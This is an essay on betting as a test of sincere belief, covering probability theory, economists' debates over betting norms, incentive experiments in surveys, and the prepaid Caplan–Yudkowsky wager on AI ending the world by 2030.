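# Bets as a Test of Sincerity in AI Risk Debates, and When Declining One Is Reasonable

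## What a bet is supposed to show about a belief

In a bet on a belief, two people who disagree about a question of fact write down what will count as an answer, and each puts up a sum of money. Whoever turns out to be right takes both sums. Economists and philosophers have long been interested in such bets, mostly because being wrong costs money in a bet and seldom does in ordinary talk. Since the early 2010s, people have also offered bets in arguments about artificial intelligence between pessimists, who think AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and skeptics, who think that such a catastrophe, or very rapid progress in AI, is unlikely. Nobody can test these predictions in advance, and a bet seems to be one of the few ways a listener can tell a considered forecast from a pose.

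Many economists hold that people who state a belief should be willing to bet on it. So do many rationalists, a loose movement of people who try to reason with explicit probabilities and who gather on the web forum LessWrong. The rule on LessWrong is that someone offered a bet should generally either take it or revise the belief until the bet no longer looks profitable. Some people also treat a refusal as a sign that the speaker never held the belief. Whether that inference is fair depends on what a bet can measure.

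### Credence, odds and the break-even probability

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose someone with credence p in a claim risks L dollars to win W dollars if the claim is true. By their own estimate, their average gain is pW − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(L + W). That fraction is the bet's break-even probability.

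Suppose someone says they are 90 percent sure of something and is offered a bet that risks 80 dollars to win 20. The break-even probability is 80/(80 + 20), or 80 percent. If they are 90 percent sure, their expected gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80, which is 10 dollars. Someone who turns that down seems to have a credence below 80 percent.

The person on the other side of this bet risks 20 dollars to win 80. If they give the claim only a 50 percent chance, they expect to gain 30 dollars. Both parties expect to profit, and would at any break-even probability between 50 and 90 percent. Such bets are possible only because the credences differ, since no odds would let two people who agree both expect a profit.

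The philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson express the same ratio by describing a bet as a ticket with a price and a prize. If the bettor would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price, they call the price divided by the prize the bettor's betting rate. In the example, the ticket costs 80 dollars and pays 100, so the ratio is 0.8. The betting interpretation defines a person's degree of belief as their betting rate.

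A person's response to a single bet gives only a bound on their credence. Accepting at 80 percent suggests a credence above 80 and refusing suggests one below, so narrowing the range takes several offers at different odds. Some people will also refuse both sides of the same bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a person whose probability is imprecise may have a buying price that differs from their selling price. Someone whose honest estimate is no more precise than "between 70 and 90 percent" might decline either side at 80 without hiding anything.

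### From Kant to Caplan

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant called betting the usual test for telling firm belief from mere persuasion, though he did not use it to calculate degrees of belief. A man may assert something so confidently that he seems to have ruled out being wrong, until somebody proposes a bet. He may then find that he would risk one ducat (about 3.5 grams of gold) but not ten, and if he imagines staking the happiness of his whole life, he discovers that his belief is not that strong. Kant's example uses a bet to show a man how firmly he believes his own claim, which is a gentler purpose than catching out an opponent.

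*Kant's wager?* (Merle, 2025) sets out the logic of Kant's passage. If a person firmly holds a proposition, they will bet on it, so if they refuse to bet, they do not firmly hold it. Accepting the bet, however, does not prove that they believe it. The argument depends on the first conditional, which Kant's own example makes somewhat doubtful because he raises the stake without changing the odds. A man who will risk one ducat at even odds but not ten may have discovered a doubt, or he may be just as confident as before but unable to spare ten ducats.

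In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey made betting into a method of measuring belief as a basis for action. He thought that looking at a person's bets was fundamentally sound, though limited. In *La prévision*, the Italian mathematician de Finetti (1937) defined the probability a person gives to an event as the rate p at which they would exchange a sure amount pS for a sum S that they receive only if the event happens.

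Both men used betting prices mainly to argue that a reasonable person's credences must fit together, rather than to expose liars. Someone who gives 60 percent to rain tomorrow and 60 percent to no rain would pay 60 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains, and another 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so this person loses 20 dollars whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and a person whose credences obey the rules of probability is safe from one.

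De Finetti's definition also has two features that public betting challenges lack. His individual must name a rate, so nobody in the theory can refuse. The sum S may be positive or negative, so the same rate applies to buying and selling, and the individual gains nothing by shading it. In a public challenge, the challenger usually picks both the side and the terms, and the other person may decline. Most of the difficulty about refusals comes from these differences.

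The modern norm owes most to two economists at George Mason University, Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan. Hanson argues that betting persuades. The reasoning, given in a comment on his Overcoming Bias blog post "Bets Argue", is that the more a person believes a claim, the more they are willing to bet on it, other things being equal, so a bet displays belief in a way that argument does not. Caplan credits Hanson with converting him. In a 2016 post on the economics site Econlib, Caplan wrote that as a child he thought betting was for fools, but "Now I think people who don't bet are knaves." He also described intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs as frauds and blowhards.

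Caplan wanted betting to discourage exaggeration. In a September 2015 Econlib post, he imagined that everyone accepted his "Betting Norm", under which public figures who refused to bet large sums on their literal statements became laughingstocks. He predicted that doom-saying and promises of utopia would vanish because no serious person could afford them. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had made a similar point when he called a bet a tax on bullshit, during the argument that followed the forecaster Nate Silver's offer to bet on the 2012 presidential election. Caplan has also claimed Kant as a forerunner. In *Kant on Betting* (Econlib, 2014), he quoted the ducat passage and said it had raised his opinion of Kant.

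### Sincerity, confidence and truth

In *The Silence of the Bets*, published on Bet On It, Caplan defends bets as a very good way to discover what people really think and to figure out who is right. Those are different purposes, and a third is to find out how confident someone is. Evidence that serves one of these purposes may be useless for the others.

A sincere person might decline the bet in the 80-dollar example because they overstated their confidence. Suppose they claim 90 percent but hold the claim at 75. They would lose 5 dollars on average by accepting, so they decline, even though they think the claim is three times as likely to be true as false. If they were then offered a bet that risked 60 dollars to win 40, they would expect to gain 15 and should accept. A person who was only pretending to believe the claim would have no reason to take either bet. A single refusal at one set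 of odds therefore can't distinguish exaggeration from pretence, and a challenger who wants to know which it is has to keep offering better terms. Accepting a bet is also ambiguous, since a person may take a bad one to feign an opinion or to get publicity.

Willingness to bet on a claim doesn't make the claim more likely to be correct. Only the outcome is evidence about that, and it is usually weak evidence. Suppose a pessimist gives a 10 percent chance to an AI catastrophe before some date and a skeptic gives it 1 percent. If the date passes without a catastrophe, the skeptic wins the bet. But the pessimist thought this outcome 90 percent likely and the skeptic thought it 99 percent likely, so the evidence favors the skeptic by a factor of only 1.1. An onlooker has learned very little about which of them had the better estimate.

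Caplan concedes the general point in a milder statement of his view, Econlib's *What a Bet Shows* (2017). He writes that most single bets are only marginally informative, and that a person who loses at 1000 to 1 may merely have been foolish to offer such odds. He gives more weight to a long record, which he compares to a tennis ranking, because one victory may be luck but steady victories against all comers are not. He had by then won 14 bets out of 14, but how impressive that is depends on the odds. A bettor with no special insight would win 14 bets in a row about once in 16,000 attempts if each was an even chance, but about 4 percent of the time if each had an 80 percent chance of winning. A record also measures the person's judgment on the questions they chose to bet on, and it lends less support to their views on very different questions.

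*What a Bet Shows* is milder, but the version on Bet On It still ends with a penalty for refusing to bet. Caplan writes that the first step toward finding people with good judgment is to stop following pundits who will not put up money, whom he compares to tennis champions who have never played a match in public. This is sensible advice for someone with limited time to read, but it supports only ignoring a pundit whose accuracy is unknown, not concluding that the pundit is a knave.

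### When a refusal would show insincerity

The stronger conclusion, that someone who refuses a bet is insincere, requires the premise that a sincere believer would have accepted it. The comment on Hanson's post includes the qualification "all else equal", and a refusal is evidence of insincerity only if many other things are equal.

A bet is a fair test of belief only if money is worth the same to the bettor whichever side wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that a man in Britain placed a bet at the time of the August 1999 solar eclipse that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A pessimist who stakes 20 dollars to win 80 in the event of human extinction has the same problem. The winnings would be worthless if they ever came, so the bet loses money on average unless the pessimist is certain of extinction, and declining it shows nothing about what the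 pessimist believes. Ordinary dislike of risk has a similar but smaller effect. A reader of Caplan's "knaves" post objected that a very cautious person may turn down excellent odds on something they are nearly sure of, and another reader replied that there must be *some* odds that person would take. De Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small, though Ramsey had already seen the drawback that people may not bother about trifles.

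The value of a bet also depends on whether the loser will pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, some philosophers think that the price of a bet therefore measures the wrong quantity, the chance that the event happens *and* the prize is paid, which may be much lower than the chance of the event alone. If the winner collects only with probability q, the break-even probability rises from L/(L + W) to L/(L + qW). For the person who is 90 percent sure but expects the other side to pay only four times in ten, the break-even probability is now about 91 percent, so they should decline. This counterparty risk is one of the exceptions LessWrong's rule allows.

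A bet also needs a disagreement that events will settle within a reasonable time. Kant's second example of a bet was about life on other planets, and he would have staked everything he had on it if experience could settle the question. Two people who disagree completely about 2050 may expect the same things of next year, which leaves them nothing to bet on that will pay out soon. Waiting also costs money. If the 80-dollar stake sits idle for ten years when it could have earned 5 percent a year, the bettor gives up about 50 dollars in returns for an expected gain of 10. The parties can avoid this lock-up cost only by keeping the stakes invested.

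A bet's resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who wins, must match what the two people are arguing about. Caplan, explaining the name of his blog, says public bets are among the best ways to turn vague verbiage into something precise. But a precise bet may no longer address the original disagreement. In a comment on the same "knaves" post, a reader named Richard Hammer doubted that a field in its early stages has the concrete observables that a bet requires. A person may firmly believe that AI will transform society and still decline a bet on a particular statistic because they think it might not reflect the change.

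Finally, arranging the bet must take no time and do no harm to reputation. An hour spent drafting terms is worth more than 10 dollars to most people who receive such offers. Hanson himself writes in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, on Overcoming Bias, that offering to bet signals that you care a great deal about the truth of one particular claim, which looks bad in casual company and in much of academic life.

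Philosophers can avoid most of these problems by defining a credence as the price a person *regards* as fair for a bet, whether or not they would enter it. This works well as a definition, but it doesn't help someone who doubts a speaker's sincerity, because the only evidence of that price is what the speaker says.

How strongly a refusal suggests insincerity therefore depends on how often sincere people refuse. Suppose 99 in 100 insincere speakers would turn down a given bet. If only 10 in 100 sincere speakers would too, a refusal is strong evidence of insincerity, about ten to one. If 90 in 100 sincere speakers would also turn it down, because the money is no use to them or the terms are wrong, the ratio falls to 1.1 and a refusal is almost no evidence. Carden (2013), in *A Bet I'd Hate to Win*, quotes Caplan's complaint that getting the people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth".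 Caplan counts this reluctance against them, but it would also appear if the assumptions often failed. The AI wagers offered, accepted or refused between 2012 and 2026 tested those assumptions, usually one or two at a time.

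## Nate Silver's 2012 offer and the economists' argument over betting

In the autumn of 2012, Nate Silver was using opinion polls to forecast the presidential election on FiveThirtyEight, his blog on the New York Times website. He gave Barack Obama about a 75 percent chance of beating Mitt Romney. Joe Scarborough, host of MSNBC's *Morning Joe*, considered the race a tossup and called anyone who disagreed an ideologue and a joke.

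On November 1, five days before the vote, Silver challenged Scarborough to a bet on Twitter. If Obama won, Scarborough would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross, and if Romney won, Silver would. The Dish's *The election could go either way ctd* (2012) reprinted the message alongside Silver's latest estimate, which had risen to 79 percent. According to HuffPost (2012), Scarborough answered that both men should donate whatever happened, and Silver responded by doubling the stake to $2,000. Later that day Scarborough promised the Red Cross $1,000 because a reader had offered to match it, but this did not amount to accepting the bet.

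Obama won, and Michigan Public (2012) reported that Silver had called all 50 states correctly. Accounts disagree about what happened to the bet. Two weeks after the election, HuffPost wrote that Scarborough had lost it and had mentioned on air a donation to Hurricane Sandy relief in Silver's name. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Silver mettle* lists a $1,000 gift that Silver made after Scarborough refused to bet, while Money Talks News' *Is the Election Already Decided?* gives the amount of Silver's gift as $2,538 and dates it before the result. Most likely Scarborough never accepted the bet and both men gave money anyway. *2012 election predictions* scored hundreds of predictions by about ten forecasters, and several of them, including the political scientist Drew Linzer, did better than Silver.

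The offer was a poor test of whether Scarborough meant what he said. Both men would risk the same sum, so someone who really thought the race was a tossup would expect to gain nothing by accepting. The money was also going to charity, so the winner wouldn't keep it. If Silver had instead risked $2,000 of his own against $1,000 of Scarborough's, with the winner keeping the money, both men would have expected to profit. Silver's expected gain would have been $370 at his estimate of 79 percent, and Scarborough's would have been $500 at 50 percent. If Scarborough had turned down those terms, there would have been more reason to doubt that he believed the race was a tossup.

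Margaret Sullivan, the newspaper's public editor, objected on other grounds. She accepted Silver's point that a candidate can have a high chance of winning even when the popular vote is close. But in *Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense* (2012), she wrote that the wager was inappropriate for someone readers saw as a Times journalist, and that it would help critics who wanted to portray him as a partisan trying to sway the election. Silver told her the offer was "half playful and half serious."

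Alex Tabarrok replied in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with his fellow George Mason economist Tyler Cowen. He thought Sullivan was worried that a bet gives a forecaster an interest in the outcome. He pointed out that Silver could remove that interest by agreeing to take either side at his model's odds. He also wanted the Times to bet part of Silver's salary on a side it chose at random, without telling him which side until after the election.

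These proposals give Silver different incentives. Suppose he published a 75 percent chance of an Obama win but privately believed 60. Backing Obama at the published odds means risking 75 dollars to win 25, which by his private estimate loses 15 dollars on average, while backing Romney gains 15. An opponent who also believes 60 percent will choose Romney and leave Silver backing Obama, so Silver has a reason to publish what he believes. If a coin chooses the side, his average is zero whatever he publishes. Publishing 60 would only cut his typical gain or loss from about 51 dollars to 49, a weak incentive that matters only if he dislikes risk. The secret bet would answer Sullivan's worry about partisanship, but it would do much less for accuracy than Tabarrok claimed.

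The slogan rests on the idea that people who talk without caring whether they are right will lose more bets than people who know their subject. A demand to bet therefore costs them more, which makes willingness to bet a sign of honest belief. In *Bets and Beliefs*, a July 2013 post on Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok added that a tax also reduces the supply of whatever it falls on. People who expect to be challenged think harder and speak more precisely, so the norm of challenging people to bet could do some good even if few bets took place.

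### Cowen's tax on ideas

Cowen had used the same image of a tax against betting three years before Silver's offer. He feared that requiring scholars to bet on their views or be ashamed would become "a tax upon ideas." Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that his first reaction was to call it a tax on false ideas. He then conceded that it was also a tax on thinking out loud, but finally decided that it fell only on people who think out loud and won't back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

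This answer works for exaggerated claims, but some improbable ideas are still worth hearing. Suppose an economist says she gives a new theory a 20 percent chance of being right. An even bet of $100 on the theory would cost her $60 on average. If the challenger put up $500 against her $100, she would expect to gain $20. The norm penalizes her only if critics treat her tentative suggestion as a flat assertion and offer odds to match. Critics often do that, and people who see her decline may not ask what the odds were.

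Commenters on Caplan's post argued about a recent case in which the economist Greg Mankiw had challenged Paul Krugman to a bet. Mankiw had doubted the Obama administration's forecast of a strong recovery, and Krugman had attacked him for it. Barkley Rosser thought Krugman was right to ignore the challenge, since the government's stimulus could work even if growth fell short of an optimistic projection. Another reader replied that the two men had been arguing about the projection, not the stimulus. A third said that negotiation is part of betting and that opening offers are seldom reasonable. This last point suggests a way to judge refusals, because a person who thinks the terms miss the dispute can propose others, and a counteroffer shows much more about what they believe than silence does.

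### Bets as hedges

Cowen also suggested that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. The economics blogger Noah Smith built on this idea in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), arguing that a bet, like any asset, makes sense only alongside everything else its owner holds. He used two of his own bets as an example. The economist Brad DeLong had given him 50-to-1 odds, with a pizza dinner as the unit, that US inflation would not pass 5 percent by July 28, 2015. Taken alone, the bet implied that Smith gave high inflation at least a 2 percent chance, since the break-even probability is 1/51. But Smith had also made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, giving him only 25-to-1 odds.

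If a dinner costs 20 dollars, Smith would win 1,000 dollars from DeLong and lose 500 to Chovanec if inflation was high, for a profit of 500 dollars. If inflation was low, he would lose 20 dollars to DeLong and win 20 from Chovanec. *Betting odds* (2015) does the same calculation in general form and gets a profit of either 25 dinners or nothing. Smith could accept both bets whatever he thought about inflation, so they didn't reveal his opinion, either separately or together.

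A single bet can hedge a risk the bettor already faces. Consider a saver who keeps 10,000 dollars in cash and would lose 500 dollars of purchasing power if inflation passed 5 percent, which she thinks has a 5 percent chance of happening. Someone offers her a bet that pays her 500 dollars if it happens and costs her 50 if it doesn't. The bet breaks even at a probability of about 9 percent, so by her own estimate it loses her 22.50 dollars on average. She may take it anyway, just as people insure their houses, because she prefers losing 50 dollars to a small risk of losing 500. An onlooker would wrongly conclude that her credence was above 9 percent.

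Hedging can also explain a refusal. A homeowner with a large fixed-rate mortgage gains from inflation, because she repays the loan in dollars that are worth less. She might give high inflation a 15 percent chance and still decline the saver's bet, since it would add to her existing exposure to inflation. This explanation only works for large stakes, because a favorable 20-dollar bet is too small to meaningfully change anyone's financial risk.

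Some bets hedge against disappointment rather than financial loss. Smith said he might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president to soften his sadness if she did. Readers of *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a LessWrong thread about his post, brought up the physicist Stephen Hawking's bet against the existence of black holes. He had spent years studying them, and winning the bet would have been some consolation if they did not exist.

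In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan replies that normal people compartmentalize. They choose investments by rules of thumb and rarely look at them again, but when they bet on inflation they think about inflation. He allows that Smith's theory may fit sophisticated investors and clever arbitrageurs. Tabarrok replies that a hedge needs another asset that pays off on the same event, and for most bets there isn't one. He once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and there was no asset he could buy to hedge that bet.

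Smith's hedge may have been less secure than he thought. In *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, DeLong (2014) reprinted the terms of his bet, under which he would pay only if unemployment also averaged at least 6 percent over the same year. If prices had jumped while unemployment was below that level, DeLong would have owed nothing, and Smith would have lost at least 500 dollars unless Chovanec's bet had the same clause.

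Cowen was not persuaded, and compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team, which people take up to express themselves. He also thought Caplan had contradicted his own theory of "rational irrationality." It holds that people reason more carefully when errors have larger consequences for them, so it is odd for Caplan to look for their real opinions in bets of a few dollars. Caplan could answer that a few dollars is still more than people risk in most talk. Experiments could test whether that is enough to change what people say.

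### Why the other side is offering

Even a person with nothing to hedge should wonder why someone wants to bet with them, because the other person may know more. Economists call this problem adverse selection. Suppose a woman thinks a claim is 60 percent likely to be true, and a stranger offers her an even bet of 100 dollars against it. If 60 percent is right, she would gain 20 dollars on average by accepting. But suppose half of such strangers know the answer and offer the bet only when the claim is false, while the other half know nothing special and always offer it. In 100 encounters, the claim is true in 60, and she gets an offer in 30 of those. It is false in 40, and she gets an offer in all of them. The claim is therefore true in only 30 of the 70 encounters where she gets an offer, or about 43 percent, and she would lose about 14 dollars on average by accepting.

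In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a much stronger result. Suppose that a group of people start from the same opinions, do not enjoy risk, and have already made every trade that suits their needs. Each then learns something in private. If someone now proposes a bet, and it is common knowledge that everyone involved would accept (each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), none of them can expect to profit from it. Each person's willingness to bet is evidence of what that person has learned, and once everyone has taken this into account, no one expects to gain from the bet.

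People do bet with each other, so at least one of the assumptions must usually be false. Some bettors start from different opinions, some enjoy the gamble, and many overestimate their own judgment. When the evidence is public, a challenger probably has a different opinion rather than private information. Adverse selection is a better reason for caution when the challenger works for the company or agency the bet is about.

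This excuse is also awkward for a confident speaker. The woman in the example may honestly decline the bet, but she does so because the offer lowered her estimate from 60 percent to 43. If she keeps telling people 60, she is not taking her own excuse seriously.

### Taste and religion

Caplan's harshest claim, in Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*, is that refusing ever to bet shows that "deep down, you know that you don't know what you're talking about." The economist Scott Sumner, who generally doesn't bet, gave his reasons on Econlib in December 2024. Before that year's presidential election, he had written that Donald Trump had a 75 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of winning the popular vote. As he recalled, the betting markets gave Trump 60 to 65 percent on the first and 25 to 30 percent on the second. A ticket paying 100 dollars if Trump won the popular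 vote would therefore have cost Sumner at most 30 dollars, and he thought it was worth 50.

Sumner didn't buy one, and Trump won both. He says that a small win would not have changed his life and that opening an account was too much trouble. A large bet would also have risked his wife's money, and she would not enjoy seeing him lose it. He feels bad when he wins 50 dollars from a friend, and he doesn't trust strangers to pay. He expects that one well-publicized win would lead hostile readers to demand more bets. He also dislikes what he calls the "cult of prediction", because he thinks that economics is about choosing good policies and that asset prices and business cycles are mostly unforecastable.

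Two of Sumner's readers disagreed with him. One said that a demand for money would discourage hostile commenters, who can now talk nonsense without risking any. Another said that small bets between friends avoid the problem of payment and often reveal that the friends don't disagree. These are reasonable arguments for betting more often, but they don't show that Sumner was insincere. He had published his estimates before the vote and passed up a bet that looked very favorable by his own numbers, though by Caplan's inference a sincere person would have taken it.

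Jeff Kaufman, who grew up as a Quaker, used to object to betting on religious grounds and answered challenges by saying "I don't bet." In *Accepting Betting* (2013), he quotes Quaker guides from Baltimore and New England that condemn gambling as a way to gain at other people's expense without giving anything in return. He concluded that this objection doesn't apply to a bet that produces a useful prediction, because someone who corrects a mistaken market price has provided a service. He now accepts bets on real disagreements about the future, though he still won't play roulette.

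Before he changed his mind, Kaufman would have refused any bet at any odds, however confident he was, so a challenger could have learned nothing about his beliefs from a refusal. Citing a rule against betting is most convincing when the person followed it before anyone challenged them and also turns down bets they would obviously win.

Cowen's distaste has more to do with manners. He suspects that people who promote betting like to watch others get their comeuppance. Caplan denied this on Econlib and cited his "Bettor's Oath", in which he promises not to shame opponents who lose. His reason is that they have more honor than people who indulge in "loose and idle talk." But the oath covers only people who bet, and Cowen was defending those who decline.

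### Paying people for true answers

Political scientists have tested whether small payments change what people claim to believe. Americans have long answered factual questions differently depending on their party. Unemployment fell from 7.1 to 5.5 percent between 1980 and 1988, under a Republican president, but in a 1988 survey only about 30 percent of strong Democrats said it had improved, compared with more than 80 percent of strong Republicans. Either the Democrats believed it had not improved, or they gave the answer that suited their party.

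In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tried to find out which by asking national samples of Americans five questions each about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. In 2004, 618 people completed the survey, and a random group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people took part. A third earned $2 per correct answer, a third saw a message asking them to be as accurate as they could, and the rest answered as in an ordinary survey. A time limit made it hard to look up answers.

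Both the money and the message significantly reduced the difference between the parties. An abstract of an earlier draft, printed in Washington Monthly, put the reduction at about half. This supports Tabarrok's view that people say things they wouldn't say with money at stake. But the message also worked, even though it offered no money. So bets may work at least partly by making people take a question seriously, which a polite request can sometimes do too.

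*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two similar experiments. In the first, some of the 795 participants received a flat fee, while for others each correct answer raised the chance of winning a $200 gift card. In the second, according to Priceonomics, participants could also earn a smaller reward by admitting they didn't know. Small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. In Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), Tabarrok took an early version as evidence that partisans don't believe their own answers. Caplan wrote in Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that the effects were large enough to surprise even him.

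The payments did not make people more accurate. Kaufman noticed that in the first experiment the average distance from the truth was 0.28 on the researchers' scale with or without the incentive. When asked what share of the two-party vote Obama had won in 2008, Republicans without an incentive said 55.3 percent on average and Democrats said 56.5. The true figure was about 53.7. If both groups had moved to 55.9, the Democrats would have been 0.6 points closer to the truth and the Republicans 0.6 points further from it.

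It is also unclear how many of the original answers were insincere. The participants in Bullock and colleagues' experiments often recognized that they didn't know the answer, so many partisans may have been guessing in their party's favor. Later research supports this reading, since the gap shrinks by about another half when researchers count only confident answers as knowledge. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review article, points out that people make up many survey answers on the spot. People who do that had no settled belief before the question, so they aren't hiding one.

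All these experiments were more like quizzes than bets. Participants could win a little money but not lose any, and the researchers already had the answers. Nobody was deciding whether to accept a wager, so the results don't show what refusing one means.

These findings show even less about forecasts of events that have never happened. Payment can get a partisan to report an unemployment figure that they remember or can work out, but nobody can remember the date of an unprecedented event. Payment might still persuade a forecaster to drop an exaggeration or admit to not knowing. But the forecaster would have to wait years for the money, and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay. Paying people brought Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer together without bringing them closer to the truth, even on questions with known answers, so agreement among paid forecasters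 about an unprecedented event would be weak evidence that they were right.

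## Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet on the end of the world

A pessimist who makes an ordinary bet on a global catastrophe collects only if it happens, and by then money may be of little use. Suppose they risk L dollars to win W, they give the catastrophe a probability of p, and money afterwards is worth a fraction v of its normal value. They gain on average only if p·v·W is greater than (1 − p)·L. If v is 0.1, a pessimist who puts p at 50 percent needs odds better than 10 to 1 instead of just better than even, and one who puts p at 10 percent needs better than 90 to 1. If the catastrophe kills everyone, v is 0 and no odds are good enough.

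For some people v is close to 0 even if they survive. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, within a few years. In *How can I bet on short timelines*, he gave about a 50 percent chance that a "point of no return", when it becomes too late to prevent disaster, would come by 2030. He wanted money mainly to help prevent that disaster and expected his savings to cover his own needs, so winnings that arrived after that point would be worth roughly nothing to him. He suggested betting with work instead of money. A capable colleague who expected AGI later would act on Kokotajlo's forecast for five years, and then Kokotajlo would act on the colleague's.

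Money may also lose value if AI goes well. If machines made food, housing and medicine almost free, an extra $1,000 would make little difference to anyone. Someone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich therefore has little use for winnings that arrive after AGI.

### Paying the pessimist first

The skeptic can solve the problem of worthless winnings by paying at the start. The economist Garett Jones called this an "uninsurance policy" in a post on Econlib (2012). The pessimist takes 1 dollar today and keeps it if disaster strikes within a dozen years. Otherwise the pessimist repays the dollar with the normal rate of return and a little extra. Jones thought a repayment of 2 dollars would be plenty if the pessimist could put up collateral, and perhaps 4 if not. Those repayments equal annual returns of about 6 and 12 percent, and the difference compensates the skeptic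 for the risk that the pessimist won't pay.

In January 2017, Caplan made a prepaid bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who has long warned that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Caplan announced on Econlib that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Nonaligned AI here means, roughly, AI that people do not control and that pursues goals they did not choose.

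Yudkowsky wrote the terms, most of which define what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would still owe the money if an AI killed 99 percent of humanity. Caplan told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he had offered to bet on complete human extinction. Yudkowsky preferred to specify the surface so that a few survivors in mine shafts would not make him lose.

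The outcome of the bet also depends on what causes the end of the world. Yudkowsky wins if an AGI outside human control has removed people from the Earth's surface and is diverting most of the resources humanity might one day have used across the universe to things of little human value. This includes an AGI that someone builds and turns loose, but Caplan wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AGI under their own control. Caplan said he would have taken the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect after any of them.

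In an ambiguous case, a third party acceptable to both men would decide, giving most weight to what had happened to humanity's future resources. The third party couldn't overrule the clause about people on the surface. Yudkowsky also agreed that if people still seem to be walking around and nothing resembling AGI is known to have happened, he can't dispute a loss by arguing that everyone lives in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them.

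If Caplan dies before 2030, his heirs collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided they inherit more than $200 from him. Without a clause like this, a person who expected to die young could profit from the bet even with no opinion about AI.

### The break-even probability

Yudkowsky received 100 dollars in 2017 and expects to repay 200 dollars in 2030 with probability 1 − p, where p is his credence that AI will have ended the world by then. To compare the two sums, let r be the yearly return he can earn above inflation, and suppose he values 100 dollars in 2017 as much as 100(1 + r)^13 dollars in 2030. He breaks even when

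(1 − p) × 200 = 100(1 + r)^13

which gives a break-even probability of

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13/2.

If r is 0, the break-even probability is 50 percent. At a 2 percent return, 100 dollars grows to about 129 dollars by 2030, and the break-even probability falls to about 35 percent. At 5 percent, it grows to about 189 dollars, and the probability falls to about 6 percent. An onlooker who doesn't know which return Yudkowsky had in mind can't tell whether he needed to think extinction by 2030 was 50 percent likely or only about 6 percent likely.

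Leaving interest aside, the bet is at even odds, because Yudkowsky gains 100 dollars if the world ends and loses 100 dollars if it doesn't. Stakes of 200 dollars against 100 would imply a credence of two-thirds, but half of the 200 is Caplan's own money being returned. Caplan himself was unsure of the odds when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2022. He said they might be two to one, but added that the prepayment included some implicit interest.

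Expecting people to be much richer in 2030 would lower the break-even probability further. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks that, if people survive, they will be so much richer by then that a dollar will matter to him only three-quarters as much as the formula assumes. Repaying 200 dollars would then feel like repaying 150. At a 2 percent return, the break-even probability would fall from 35 percent to about 14 percent. Someone could therefore take the pessimist's side partly because they expect AI to make people richer.

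The parties can deal with this by making repayment depend on the world staying roughly as it is. LessWrong's *Bets registry*, a list of members' wagers, includes one that Yudkowsky made in 2012 with a user called MixedNuts. One party pays 100 dollars in 2012 and gets back 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form and people still face disease, old age and work. Neither extinction nor utopia would meet that condition, so the 200 dollars would be due only in a world where money probably still mattered. The terms are a poor guide to anyone's credence, though, because doubling money over a century takes a return of only 0.7 percent a year, which is very little compensation for the wait.

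### Is it just a loan?

Caplan wrote that he saw himself as betting mainly that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent. At that rate, he could have turned 100 dollars into 200 by 2030 without the bet. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, though still far more likely than the end of the world.

This is a sensible way for a saver to look at the bet. If AI destroys the world, Caplan loses his 100 dollars whether he sent it to Yudkowsky or left it in a bank. If the world survives, he gets 200 dollars from Yudkowsky, compared with about 129 from a bank paying 2 percent. As long as he was going to save the money anyway and trusts Yudkowsky to pay, the bet is better than a savings account whatever chance he gives extinction by 2030, even 60 percent.

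The break-even formula compares the repayment with having money to spend now. That saver's credence is well above the 35 percent break-even probability, so by that standard she would do better to spend the 100 dollars while she can. Once she has decided to save it, however, the chance of extinction reduces the value of both options equally and does not affect which is better. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that someone who knew for certain that the world would end in 2030 should not bother saving for retirement.

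In a comment on Caplan's announcement, Scott Sumner raised the matching objection from the borrower's side, asking how the deal differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. A pessimist who can borrow at a real rate below 5.5 percent does better with a bank loan, whatever probability they assign to the world ending. Kokotajlo, who had already made a prepaid bet of his own, reached the same conclusion about such bets. He estimated that with an ordinary low-interest loan he would repay about $130 for each $100 he received.

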